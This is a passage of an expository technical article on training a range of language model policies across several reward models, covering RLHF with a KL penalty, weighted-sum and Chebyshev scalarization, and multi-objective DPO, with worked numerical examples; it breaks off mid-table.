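# Approximating the Pareto Front of Language Model Policies Across Several Reward Models

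## Why train a range of policies instead of one?

Researchers who train language models treat them as *policies*, or rules that give each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Developers change the policy by fine-tuning the model, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the neural network) after initial training. If a developer cares about a single quality and can measure it, there is one best policy to aim for. Usually a developer cares about several, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and improving one can worsen another. There is then a range of best policies, each suited to a different view of what matters more. The scores of these policies form the Pareto front.

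### Fine-tuning against a reward model

The standard method for training a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments about which of several responses to a prompt is better, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

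In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human comparisons to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the team trained a reward model to score the chosen one above the rest. On style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the fine-tuned model's text to the original's about 86 percent of the time. On summarization, after 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the results, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick check on accuracy. A reward model learns labelers' shortcuts along with their judgments. Three years later, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and the release of ChatGPT made the technique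 famous.

Reward models have a second weakness. They are trustworthy only on responses that resemble their training data, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding responses that do not. Developers guard against this with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's response distribution away from that of a *reference model*, normally the instruction-following model from which the training starts. With π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model and r for the reward, the training maximizes

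E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy generates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model would almost never give.

Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. It gives each response the probability

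π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a prompt with two possible responses that the reference model gives equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. At β = 1 the best policy gives the better response 73 percent of the time, and at β = 0.25 it does so 98 percent of the time. A small β buys more reward and more risk. When Ziegler and colleagues let a policy drift further from its starting point, its reward rose and its text became less natural. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still gives the same reason for the penalty, namely that a policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

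Even with one reward model, training involves a trade-off, and the choice of β fixes it before training begins. Each additional reward model introduces further trade-offs.

### Where several reward models come from

The reason to train a range of policies is usually that two criteria rank the same responses differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one of its examples, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, so it wins on helpfulness, while the other wins on harmlessness. A single ranking has to put one of them first, which loses the information that each was better on a different criterion.

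*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that some early models became so cautious that they were much less useful. The developers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also traced some of the trouble to their data, which included examples of what to avoid but none of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. Two reward models can conflict more than the qualities they represent, and better data may then help more than a better compromise between the models.

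Different groups of people are another source of multiple reward models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that opinions vary on aesthetics, politics and fairness, and that people want different things from an assistant. Some developers have stressed harmless answers, while others have asked for helpful ones that do not evade the question. A developer could fit one reward model to each group's judgments, and the mathematics would be the same as for two criteria. It is harder to say how much of the observed disagreement reflects real differences in values. In the 2019 experiments on GPT-2, the researchers themselves agreed on only about 60 percent of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25 percent, and they attributed much of the disagreement to responses of nearly equal quality.

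### Preference weights, dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a developer has four policies and has scored each from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaging over many prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
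| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The pairs of numbers in the column headings are *preference weights*, which are non-negative, sum to 1, and set how much each reward counts. Multiplying each reward by its preference weight and adding the results gives a single score, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. *Weighted-sum training*, also called linear scalarization, is fine-tuning with that score as the reward. The rewards need comparable scales for the preference weights to be meaningful, since a reward that runs from 0 to 100 would dominate one that runs from 0 to 1 at equal preference weights.

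One policy *dominates* another when it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Policy B dominates D because it is both more helpful and more harmless. No choice of preference weights makes D the best policy, even though D is more harmless than A and more helpful than C. No available policy dominates A, B or C, so each is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that any available policy that beats it on one reward scores lower on another. The Pareto front is the set of their scores, (9, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 9).

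Dominance involves no preference weights, which is its attraction. Anyone who wants more of both qualities can agree to throw out D without agreeing on anything else. Choosing among the other three does take a view. C has the highest weighted sum as long as helpfulness gets a preference weight below about 0.43, B wins from there up to about 0.67, and A wins above that. (Every policy on this front wins somewhere, which is not guaranteed; the next section takes up what a weighted sum can miss.)

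Pareto-optimality is defined over the available policies, so it only makes sense relative to a training procedure. Rame and colleagues note that a better starting model, more data or a better algorithm could improve on any front that researchers have found, so the true front of a real language model is unknown. A method produces an *empirical front*, which approximates the true one, and a fair comparison of two methods holds the rest of the procedure fixed. That includes the KL penalty, since a looser penalty can raise both rewards but make the text stranger.

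### One training run per trade-off

The direct way to get a front is to pick several settings of the preference weights and run weighted-sum training once for each. For language models, this is called multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. In Rame and colleagues' description, the developer first trains all the policies. Once the user's preferences are known, the developer picks the policy that scores best by those preferences on a set of validation prompts and uses it from then on.

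The method is simple and needs no new theory, but the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. With two rewards and steps of 0.1, the preference weights run from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in eleven settings, so the developer needs eleven reinforcement learning runs and has eleven models to store. Three rewards at the same spacing need 66 runs, four need 286 and five need 1,001. A coarser grid saves money but leaves gaps that can matter. In the invented example, raising the preference weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.4 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 replaces B with A and lowers harmlessness by four points. Real policies are closer to a continuum than a list of four, but a small change in preference weights can still produce a large change in behavior, and nobody knows beforehand where on the grid that will happen.

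In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model for all trade-offs in 8.95 GPU hours, which they put at a tenth of the compute needed to train a policy per preference. That implies roughly 90 GPU hours for the direct approach in their experiments. This is not much computing by industrial standards, but the ratio would carry over to a larger model. For some of their tasks, Rame and colleagues trained the weighted-sum baseline only at equal preference weights because they lacked the computing power to do more. Researchers therefore use MORLHF mostly for comparison, running it where they have enough compute and measuring how close less demanding methods come.

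### The case for choosing after training

The fullest argument for training a range of policies, rather than settling on one trade-off and training once, predates the application to language models. It appears in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022). In their account, engineers usually combine everything they care about into one reward, train, look at the behavior, adjust the reward and train again until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind, because the engineers see only the few combinations they happened to try. Their example is a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. A first study used a single reward and got acceptable behavior. A later one examined the policies produced by several ways of combining the goals, and some of them were better than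 anything in the first. The over-cautious assistants of 2022 fit the pattern too, since the developers discovered the imbalance from the trained models and then changed the mix.

Preference weights affect behavior only through training, and doubling the weight on a reward need not double the behavior it rewards. An engineer who sets the weights in advance is therefore guessing at the outcome, and is also making a decision that may belong to somebody else. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) note in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, drawing on decision analysis, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. A hospital administrator may not know whether helpfulness deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but she may know immediately which of three sets of sample answers she would put in front of patients.

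Preferences may also be unknown at training time, or change afterwards. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Computing a new plan every morning may be infeasible, but the system could look one up in a set computed in advance. Similarly, a company may offer a language model to many customers with different preferences, or to one customer who wants blunt answers at work and gentler ones at home.

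Hayes and colleagues make two further arguments, which carry over less well to language models. The first is that separate scores help explain decisions. A robot with a separate score for each goal could report that swerving around a vase would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by half a percent, while a robot with a single score could report only a lower total. That is a good reason to keep the reward scores separate, but a developer can do so and still train a single policy. The second is that a weighted sum cannot express some preferences, such as wanting the most helpful policy that meets a minimum level of harmlessness. A finished front lets someone choose that policy without writing down a formula, but most of the methods for language models build their fronts from weighted sums, so they inherit part of the limitation.

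Rame and colleagues argue that a model trained with RLHF on one reward reflects the tastes of a small pool of paid annotators, many of them in the United States, and engineering decisions that often go undocumented. They argue that letting users choose the trade-off between rewards after training would make that choice visible and could serve under-represented groups better. The paper does not test this fairness argument. Its experiments measure reward scores, not whether users who choose the trade-off get models that suit them better.

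### The case for a single policy

Some researchers doubt that problems with several objectives ever need special methods. Roijers and colleagues quote Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. On that view, a problem with several objectives is a single-objective problem that nobody has fully specified. Advocates of multi-objective methods partly agree. Hayes and colleagues accept that conventional optimization is enough for someone who can state their preferences as a linear combination of the objectives, and Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, says that single-policy methods may be enough when preferences are fixed.

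The practical objections seem to me the weightier ones, though they rest on reasoning more than on measurement.

A developer who ships one policy has only one model to test. If users can move along a front, every setting is in effect a different model, and a safety check at one setting gives only indirect evidence about the others. Each update to the data or the reward models means checking the whole range again, and when a user reports a harmful answer, the developer has to know which setting produced it. A company may also reasonably hold that nobody should be able to trade harmlessness away below some level, and a single policy enforces that without extra mechanisms. Personalization has social risks too, which come up later in the discussion of how a policy is chosen.

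These objections apply mainly to letting every user adjust the trade-off between rewards. They apply less to a developer who produces a front privately, looks at how much harmlessness is lost for each extra point of helpfulness, and then ships one policy from that front. That developer tests and maintains only the model that ships.

Both uses need a way to approximate the front with less compute than MORLHF, and researchers have found three main ones. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) trains one policy for each setting of the preference weights, but without reinforcement learning. Other methods train a few experts, typically one per reward, and combine their parameters (a *rewarded soup*) or their outputs in whatever proportions the user wants. A *preference-conditioned policy* is one model that takes the preference weights as an input and adapts its responses to them.

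## Can a weighted sum of rewards reach every Pareto-optimal policy?

In the invented table above, policy D scored lower than B on both rewards. If B were unavailable, D, at (5, 5), would be Pareto-optimal, because A is less harmless and C is less helpful. But D's weighted sum is 5.0 at every setting of the preference weights, while the better of A and C always scores at least about 5.8, so weighted-sum training would not produce D at any setting.

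Researchers call a Pareto-optimal policy *supported* if it has the highest weighted sum of rewards for some strictly positive preference weights, and *unsupported* otherwise. Methods built on weighted sums cannot reach unsupported policies such as D. This matters less for language models than the example suggests, because a developer can mix policies.

### A maximizer is Pareto-optimal if every reward counts

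If all preference weights are strictly positive, any available policy π with the highest weighted sum of rewards is Pareto-optimal. A policy that dominated π would score at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Because the weights are positive, its weighted sum would be higher than π's, which contradicts the choice of π. The proof works for any set of available policies.

A policy that maximizes the weighted sum may not be Pareto-optimal if a preference weight is zero, because another policy may be better only on the reward that no longer counts. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with several rewards, gives an example with five options. Two of them tie for the best score on the first reward, at 0.8, but one scores 0.2 on the second reward and the other scores 0.7. With all the weight on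 the first reward, both maximize the weighted sum, even though the option scoring 0.2 is not Pareto-optimal. A maximizer is then guaranteed only to be *weakly* Pareto-optimal, which means that no available policy is better on every reward at once.

Lee and colleagues point out that MORLHF has this problem at the ends of its grid, where one reward has zero weight. Experts trained on a single reward have the same problem. If a curt refusal and a helpful one both get the maximum harmlessness score, training only on harmlessness does not favor the helpful one. Giving helpfulness a preference weight of 0.01 would break the tie.

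### Coin flips make the attainable set convex

D was unsupported in an example with only three policies left. A developer who has policies A and C can make many more by flipping a coin for each prompt to decide which one answers. With a fair coin, expected helpfulness is the average of 9 and 3, or 6, and expected harmlessness is the average of 2 and 9, or 5.5. This mixture beats D on both rewards. A biased coin gives other points on the line segment between (9, 2) and (3, 9).

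The *attainable set* is the set of reward scores that the available policies can reach. If every mixture of available policies is also available, the attainable set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

D's problem cannot occur when the attainable set is convex. On a plot with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, the points that are better than a Pareto-optimal policy on both rewards form a quadrant above and to the right of it, and the attainable set does not enter that quadrant. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, and here it has to pass through the policy's point. All points on that line have the same weighted sum for one pair of preference weights, and every attainable point lies on the line or below it. The policy therefore has the highest weighted sum at those weights. Neither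 weight can be negative, because a line that sloped upward would cut into the quadrant.

This argument allows one of the preference weights to be zero, which may be necessary at the ends of a rounded front. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes on decision-making under uncertainty, proves that strictly positive weights suffice when the attainable set has finitely many corners with flat faces between them. The notes also prove that the attainable set has this shape whenever the problem has finitely many states and actions and the objectives differ only in their rewards. Language models meet these conditions if responses have a maximum length, since the number of possible texts is then finite and adding a token has the same effect whichever reward model later scores the text. So if all possible policies are allowed, every Pareto-optimal policy is supported.

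### Three responses to one prompt

A smaller example, with one prompt and three possible responses, shows what this guarantee does not cover. The letters now refer to these responses instead of the earlier policies. A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4).

If a policy must always give the same response, C is Pareto-optimal, since A and B each beat it on only one reward. But maximizing a weighted sum never selects C, because C scores 0.4 at any preference weights and either A or B always scores at least 0.5. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the policies have to be deterministic.

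If policies can be random, choosing between A and B with a fair coin flip scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates C. Random choice between two models is a useful baseline for any method of combining them. It requires storing both models but running only one, and it needs no further training. If a method's front falls below the straight line between its two endpoints, the method does worse than choosing randomly between the endpoint models.

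Maximizing the weighted sum does not reliably produce the coin flip, however. At equal preference weights, A, B and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so training could end at any of them, depending on the starting point and chance. At (0.51, 0.49), always giving A is the only maximizer. The best policy jumps from always B to always A as the preference weight on the first reward passes 0.5, so a grid of eleven evenly spaced weights would produce five copies of B, five copies of A and one arbitrary mixture. Qiu and colleagues describe the same problem wherever a stretch of the front is flat, since all the policies on it maximize the same weighted sum and the developer cannot use the weights to select a particular one.

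It is also reasonable to object that the coin flip's (0.5, 0.5) is an average over many answers, and that no single answer is balanced. If A is a dangerous but complete reply and B is a flat refusal, half the people who ask get the dangerous reply. Somebody who wants each answer to be moderately good on both counts would choose C, and the theorem about expected rewards does not address that preference. Grand-Clément raises a related worry about random policies in medicine, where a doctor may find it hard to explain that a random number generator determined part of the treatment.

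### What a network of limited capacity can miss

The convexity argument assumes that every mixture of available policies is also available. A developer can satisfy this assumption by keeping two models and choosing between them at random for each response. A single network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent the mixture, even if it can represent both policies separately. Lee and colleagues call the assumption "an idealization for any single parameterization".

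Grand-Clément's proof shows that such a network would have to average the two policies' next-token probabilities at each step, weighting each policy in proportion to how probable it made the text so far. If a response opens in a way that only one of the two policies would write, the network has to continue as that policy. With fixed weights, it would in effect choose a policy at random for each token, which could join the start of one answer to the end of another.

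A tiny invented network shows how this goes wrong. Responses have two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The response *aa* scores (1, 0), *bb* scores (0, 1), and *ab* and *ba* both score (0.4, 0.4). The network cannot see its first token when it writes the second, so it writes *a* with the same probability t both times. Its expected rewards are

0.8t + 0.2t² and 0.8(1 − t) + 0.2(1 − t)².

Raising t always improves the first reward and lowers the second, so every value of t is Pareto-optimal among the policies this network can represent. But for any preference weights, the weighted sum is convex in t and therefore highest at t = 0 or t = 1. Weighted-sum training never leads to the balanced policy at t = 0.5, which scores (0.45, 0.45). A network that could condition on its first token would score (0.5, 0.5) by choosing that token at random and repeating it.

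Varying the preference weights yields points from all parts of the front only if the front is convex, which for rewards means that it has no dents. This rule was already well known in engineering optimization when *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explained it geometrically. The tiny network's front lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so a weighted sum can reach only the endpoints.

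Real language models condition on all the preceding text and have billions of parameters, so their fronts probably sag much less. But the proof does not cover them, and training may fail to find the best policy a network can represent.

### The KL penalty leaves one best policy

MORLHF normally maximizes the weighted sum minus a KL penalty, and this removes the ties. Write s(y) for the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ of response y to a given prompt x. Training maximizes

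Σ π(y|x) s(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the sum runs over all responses. Take the exponential formula from the previous section, with the weighted sum in place of the single reward:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(s(y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) as before. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, build MODPO on this identity. Substitute it into the training objective, and the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

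β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So π\* is the best policy, and no other policy ties with it. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same formula to single actions, as a target for each update of the policy. (An exponential of a sum is a product, so π\* is also a product of powers of the single-reward optima, which is the basis for methods that mix experts' outputs.)

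In the three-response example, suppose the reference model gives each response with probability 1/3 and β = 0.1. At equal preference weights, the weighted sum of rewards is 0.5 for A and B and 0.4 for C. Dividing by β gives 5, 5 and 4, and the exponentials are 148.4, 148.4 and 54.6. Normalizing these shows that the best policy gives A and B with probability 0.422 each and C with probability 0.155. Its expected score on each reward is 0.422 + 0.4 × 0.155 = 0.484.

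The penalized scores show how the tie breaks. Always answering A has a KL divergence of 1.10 from the reference model, so its 0.5 falls to 0.390. The fair coin flip has a divergence of 0.41 and keeps 0.459. The optimum keeps 0.476, because giving C some probability brings the policy closer still to the reference model and costs little reward. Changing the preference weights now moves the policy smoothly:

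| Preference weights | Probability of A, B, C | Expected rewards, β = 0.1 | Expected rewards, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | (0.484, 0.484) | anything from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | (0.685, 0.287) | (1, 0) |
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | (0.830, 0.149) | (1, 0) |
| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.94, 0.02, 0.05 | (0.955, 0.036) | (1, 0) |

Moving the first preference weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the first reward by 0.35, but moving it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 0.13. Such uneven spacing is an old complaint about weighted sums, and *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* proposes concentrating further runs on the parts of the front that the first runs left empty.

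The penalty lowers both rewards. On reward alone, the coin flip, at (0.5, 0.5), dominates the penalized optimum, at (0.484, 0.484), but the coin flip's KL divergence is five times as large. The penalized optimum is Pareto-optimal among policies that stay at least as close to the reference model, because any such policy that dominated it would also have a higher penalized score. Lee and colleagues treat the lost reward as an error term, which shrinks as β does. At β = 1 the score in this example is 0.469, barely above the reference model's 0.467, and it approaches 0.5 as β approaches zero.

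The penalized score is guaranteed a unique optimum only over all possible policies, so a network that can represent only some of them can still have ties. For the two-token network with a uniform reference model, the penalized score has a single peak in t if β is at least 0.05, and the peak moves smoothly as the preference weights change. Below 0.05, at equal preference weights, there are two equally high peaks, and training may settle on either. A strong enough penalty can therefore let a weighted sum reach some otherwise unsupported policies.

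### Floors and worst scores

Preference weights are an exchange rate between objectives, such as how much harmlessness a developer would give up for another unit of helpfulness. Many requirements do not have this form.

The minimum level of harmlessness mentioned in the previous section is one of them. Let the first reward in the three-response example be helpfulness and the second harmlessness, and set the floor at 0.3. Without a KL penalty, the most helpful policy that meets the floor gives A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. That policy is supported, but only at equal preference weights, where every other mixture of A and B ties with it. With the penalty at β = 0.1, a preference weight of about 0.546 on helpfulness produces harmlessness of 0.3. The developer can't tell this weight from the floor alone and has to find it by trial. If the developer then halves β, the weight that meets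 the same floor becomes about 0.522.

Another goal is to make the lowest score as high as possible, which might appeal to a developer with one reward model for each group of users. In Grand-Clément's example, the choice between A and B, the best policy under this goal is a fair coin flip. A policy's lowest score equals the lowest weighted sum that any preference weights could give it, so the goal is to maximize the weighted sum under the least favorable preference weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to recast the goal as a search for the preference weights that minimize the highest attainable weighted sum. That highest sum is a convex function of the preference weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For A and B, the search ends at equal preference weights, where the two tie, so it finds the right weights but not yet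 the mixture.

Maximizing the lowest score can also allow policies that aren't Pareto-optimal. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, policies scoring (1, 1) and (1, 2) have the same lowest score, though the second dominates the first. At least one policy that maximizes the lowest score is always Pareto-optimal, but an algorithm may return one that isn't.

### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization is the main alternative to the weighted sum. The developer first finds r₁\*, …, rₙ\*, the best attainable score on each reward taken alone. The goal is then to minimize

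max over i of wᵢ (rᵢ\* + ι − rᵢ(π)),

where rᵢ(π) is the policy's expected score on reward i and ι is a small positive number. In words, the developer measures how far the policy falls short of the best score on each reward, multiplies each shortfall by its preference weight, and makes the largest result as small as possible.

For responses A and B, the best scores are 1 and 1. Ignoring ι, preference weights of (0.7, 0.3) select the mixture that scores (0.7, 0.3), because both weighted shortfalls are 0.21 and reducing one would increase the other. Equal weights select the even mixture. Different weights therefore select different mixtures on the flat part of the front, where a weighted sum cannot single out any one mixture.

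Chebyshev scalarization can also find policies in the dents of the Pareto front. If the policy must always give the same response, it chooses C whenever the first preference weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. Policies with equal Chebyshev scores lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner can touch the bottom of a dent that the straight line of equal weighted sums cannot reach. Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or not, minimizes the Chebyshev score for some strictly positive preference weights. Some minimizers may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, but a unique minimizer is always Pareto-optimal.

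The method is harder to train with because finding the best score on each reward takes extra work and the maximum makes the objective non-smooth. Qiu and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as a game in which an opponent keeps shifting emphasis to the reward with the largest weighted shortfall. Their guarantees assume finite sets of states and actions and policies that can mix freely. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine a Chebyshev objective with actor-critic training, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its future reward. They prove how much data their algorithm needs, but only to reach a Pareto-stationary policy, one that no small adjustment can improve on every reward at once.

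Chebyshev scalarization is harder to apply to language models because standard reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, while the Chebyshev objective depends on averages over many responses. Applying the formula to each response separately changes the goal. At equal preference weights, A and B then each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5 and C has 0.3, so the best policy always gives C. This suits a developer who wants every answer to be balanced, but not one who cares only about averages. If the second developer already trains with a KL penalty, they have less need of Chebyshev scalarization because the penalty breaks the ties.

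## How does multi-objective direct preference optimization train one policy per trade-off?

Zhou and colleagues built MODPO by extending direct preference optimization (DPO), which handles a single criterion. MODPO training targets the same KL-penalized best policy as MORLHF, but uses a classification loss on pairs of responses instead of reinforcement learning.

### Direct preference optimization

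DPO learns from *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of a prompt x, the response y⁺ that an annotator preferred, and the response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. RLHF uses the same pairs to train a reward model, usually under the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Under this model, an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

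If the two rewards are equal, annotators split evenly. With a reward gap of 1, 73 percent prefer the better response, and with a gap of 2, 88 percent do. These percentages depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined this with the exponential formula, solved for the reward as in the previous section:

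r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · Δ, where Δ = log(π\*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π\*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)).

Δ, the *log-ratio gap*, measures how far the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses away from the reference model's odds. At Δ = 0 the odds are unchanged, and at Δ = 1 the policy has multiplied the odds of y₁ over y₂ by e, or about 2.7. Since βΔ equals the reward gap, it can take the reward gap's place in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO then adjusts the policy to minimize

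−E[ log σ(βΔ) ],

averaged over the preference pairs, with the preferred response in first position. This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, except that the language model itself now plays the part of the reward model. The developer trains no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that nothing is lost by writing rewards this way, since every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has such a form once a constant for each prompt is set aside.

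Training on each pair raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a strength proportional to σ(−βΔ), the probability of the opposite label according to the current policy. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so this factor is initially 1/2 for every pair. Later, it is smaller for pairs that the policy already orders correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

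Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual algorithm for RLHF) at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could train on the classifier directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO over PPO 58 percent of the time in a direct comparison. However, the DPO policy learns only from a fixed set of pairs, and the paper left open how well it generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model. In a small test on news articles, DPO kept its lead over PPO.

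### Deriving the MODPO loss

A weighted sum of rewards has no preference labels, because nobody asks annotators to compare responses under a weighting such as 60 percent helpfulness and 40 percent harmlessness. MODPO instead uses the labels for one criterion, k, and accounts for all the others with reward models.

The derivation starts from the same equation as DPO's, with the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ in place of the single reward. Moving every reward except r_k to the right-hand side and dividing by w_k gives

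r_k = (β/w_k) log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) − (1/w_k) Σ w_i r_i + (β/w_k) log Z(x),

where the sum runs over all criteria other than k. Subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another removes Z(x) again, and what remains is

gap in r_k = (β/w_k) Δ − (1/w_k) Σ w_i · (gap in r_i).

The labels in dataset k depend on the gap in r_k through the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the right-hand side into that model gives the MODPO loss,

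−E[ log σ( (β/w_k) Δ − m ) ], where m = (1/w_k) Σ w_i · (r_i(x, y⁺) − r_i(x, y⁻)).

The expectation runs over the pairs in dataset k. The term m is the *margin*. It does not depend on the policy, so the developer can train the other reward models once and reuse them for every choice of preference weights. If w_k = 1, the margin is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Zhou and colleagues' published code adds two lines to a DPO implementation.

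The other reward models can also come from DPO. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model π with DPO on harmlessness labels and used β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the harmlessness reward. The same model served as the policy for a harmlessness weight of 1. They also tried swapping the roles of the two datasets and using a conventional reward model, and none of the variants was clearly best.

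MODPO needs at least one dataset of preference pairs, but the labels can be random. Random labels imply a reward gap of zero for criterion k, so the loss is lowest where βΔ equals the weighted gap in the other rewards. A developer can therefore train on any set of reward models, including ones that count errors and were built without comparisons.

The rewards still need comparable scales. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of r_k, but a reward model that adds up penalties can have any scale.

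### A worked example

Suppose k is helpfulness, β = 0.1 and the preference weights are (0.5, 0.5). One response scores 2 higher than another on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness. A helpfulness gap of 2 means about 88 percent of annotators call the first response more helpful.

The margin is (0.5/0.5) · (−1) = −1, and β/w_k is 0.2, so the loss applies σ to 0.2Δ + 1. If the labels split 88 to 12, the loss is lowest when this expression equals the true helpfulness gap of 2, which gives Δ = 5. The policy then multiplies the odds in favor of the first response by e⁵, or about 148. Computing Δ directly gives the same value, because the weighted sum of the gaps is 0.5 · 2 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, and dividing it by β gives 5.

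If the harmlessness gap is −3 instead, the condition becomes 0.2Δ + 3 = 2, so Δ = −5, and the policy learns to prefer the response that most annotators called less helpful. This happens even though the only labels in the loss are for helpfulness. At Δ = 0, the margin alone predicts that 95 percent of annotators prefer the first response, but only 88 percent do, so training lowers Δ until the two percentages match.

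This depends on the minority labels. If the dataset's only label for the pair favors the first response, the loss keeps pushing Δ upward, though only weakly, because the margin already makes that label likely. The downward push has to come from similar pairs where annotators chose the safer response. Real datasets usually have one label per pair and rely on the network to generalize between prompts, so the exact minimum describes what the policy would learn from a large, consistent dataset.

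### DPO soups and loss weighting

Two simpler methods extend DPO to several criteria when each criterion has its own preference labels. A *DPO soup* trains one expert with DPO on each dataset and then averages the experts' parameters, as the next section describes. *DPO loss weighting* trains one policy per trade-off by minimizing a weighted sum of the DPO losses on all the datasets.

Loss weighting and MODPO have different target policies. For a pair with labels on both criteria, the weighted loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) equals the weighted average of the two label frequencies. Loss weighting therefore averages the annotators' votes, while MODPO averages the underlying rewards. The table gives the Δ that minimizes each loss at β = 0.1, for the pair with a helpfulness gap of 2.

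| Preference weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | MODPO, harmlessness gap −1 | Loss weighting, harmlessness gap −1 | MODPO, harmlessness gap −3 | Loss weighting, harmlessness gap −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 14 | 11.4 | 10 | 9.2 |
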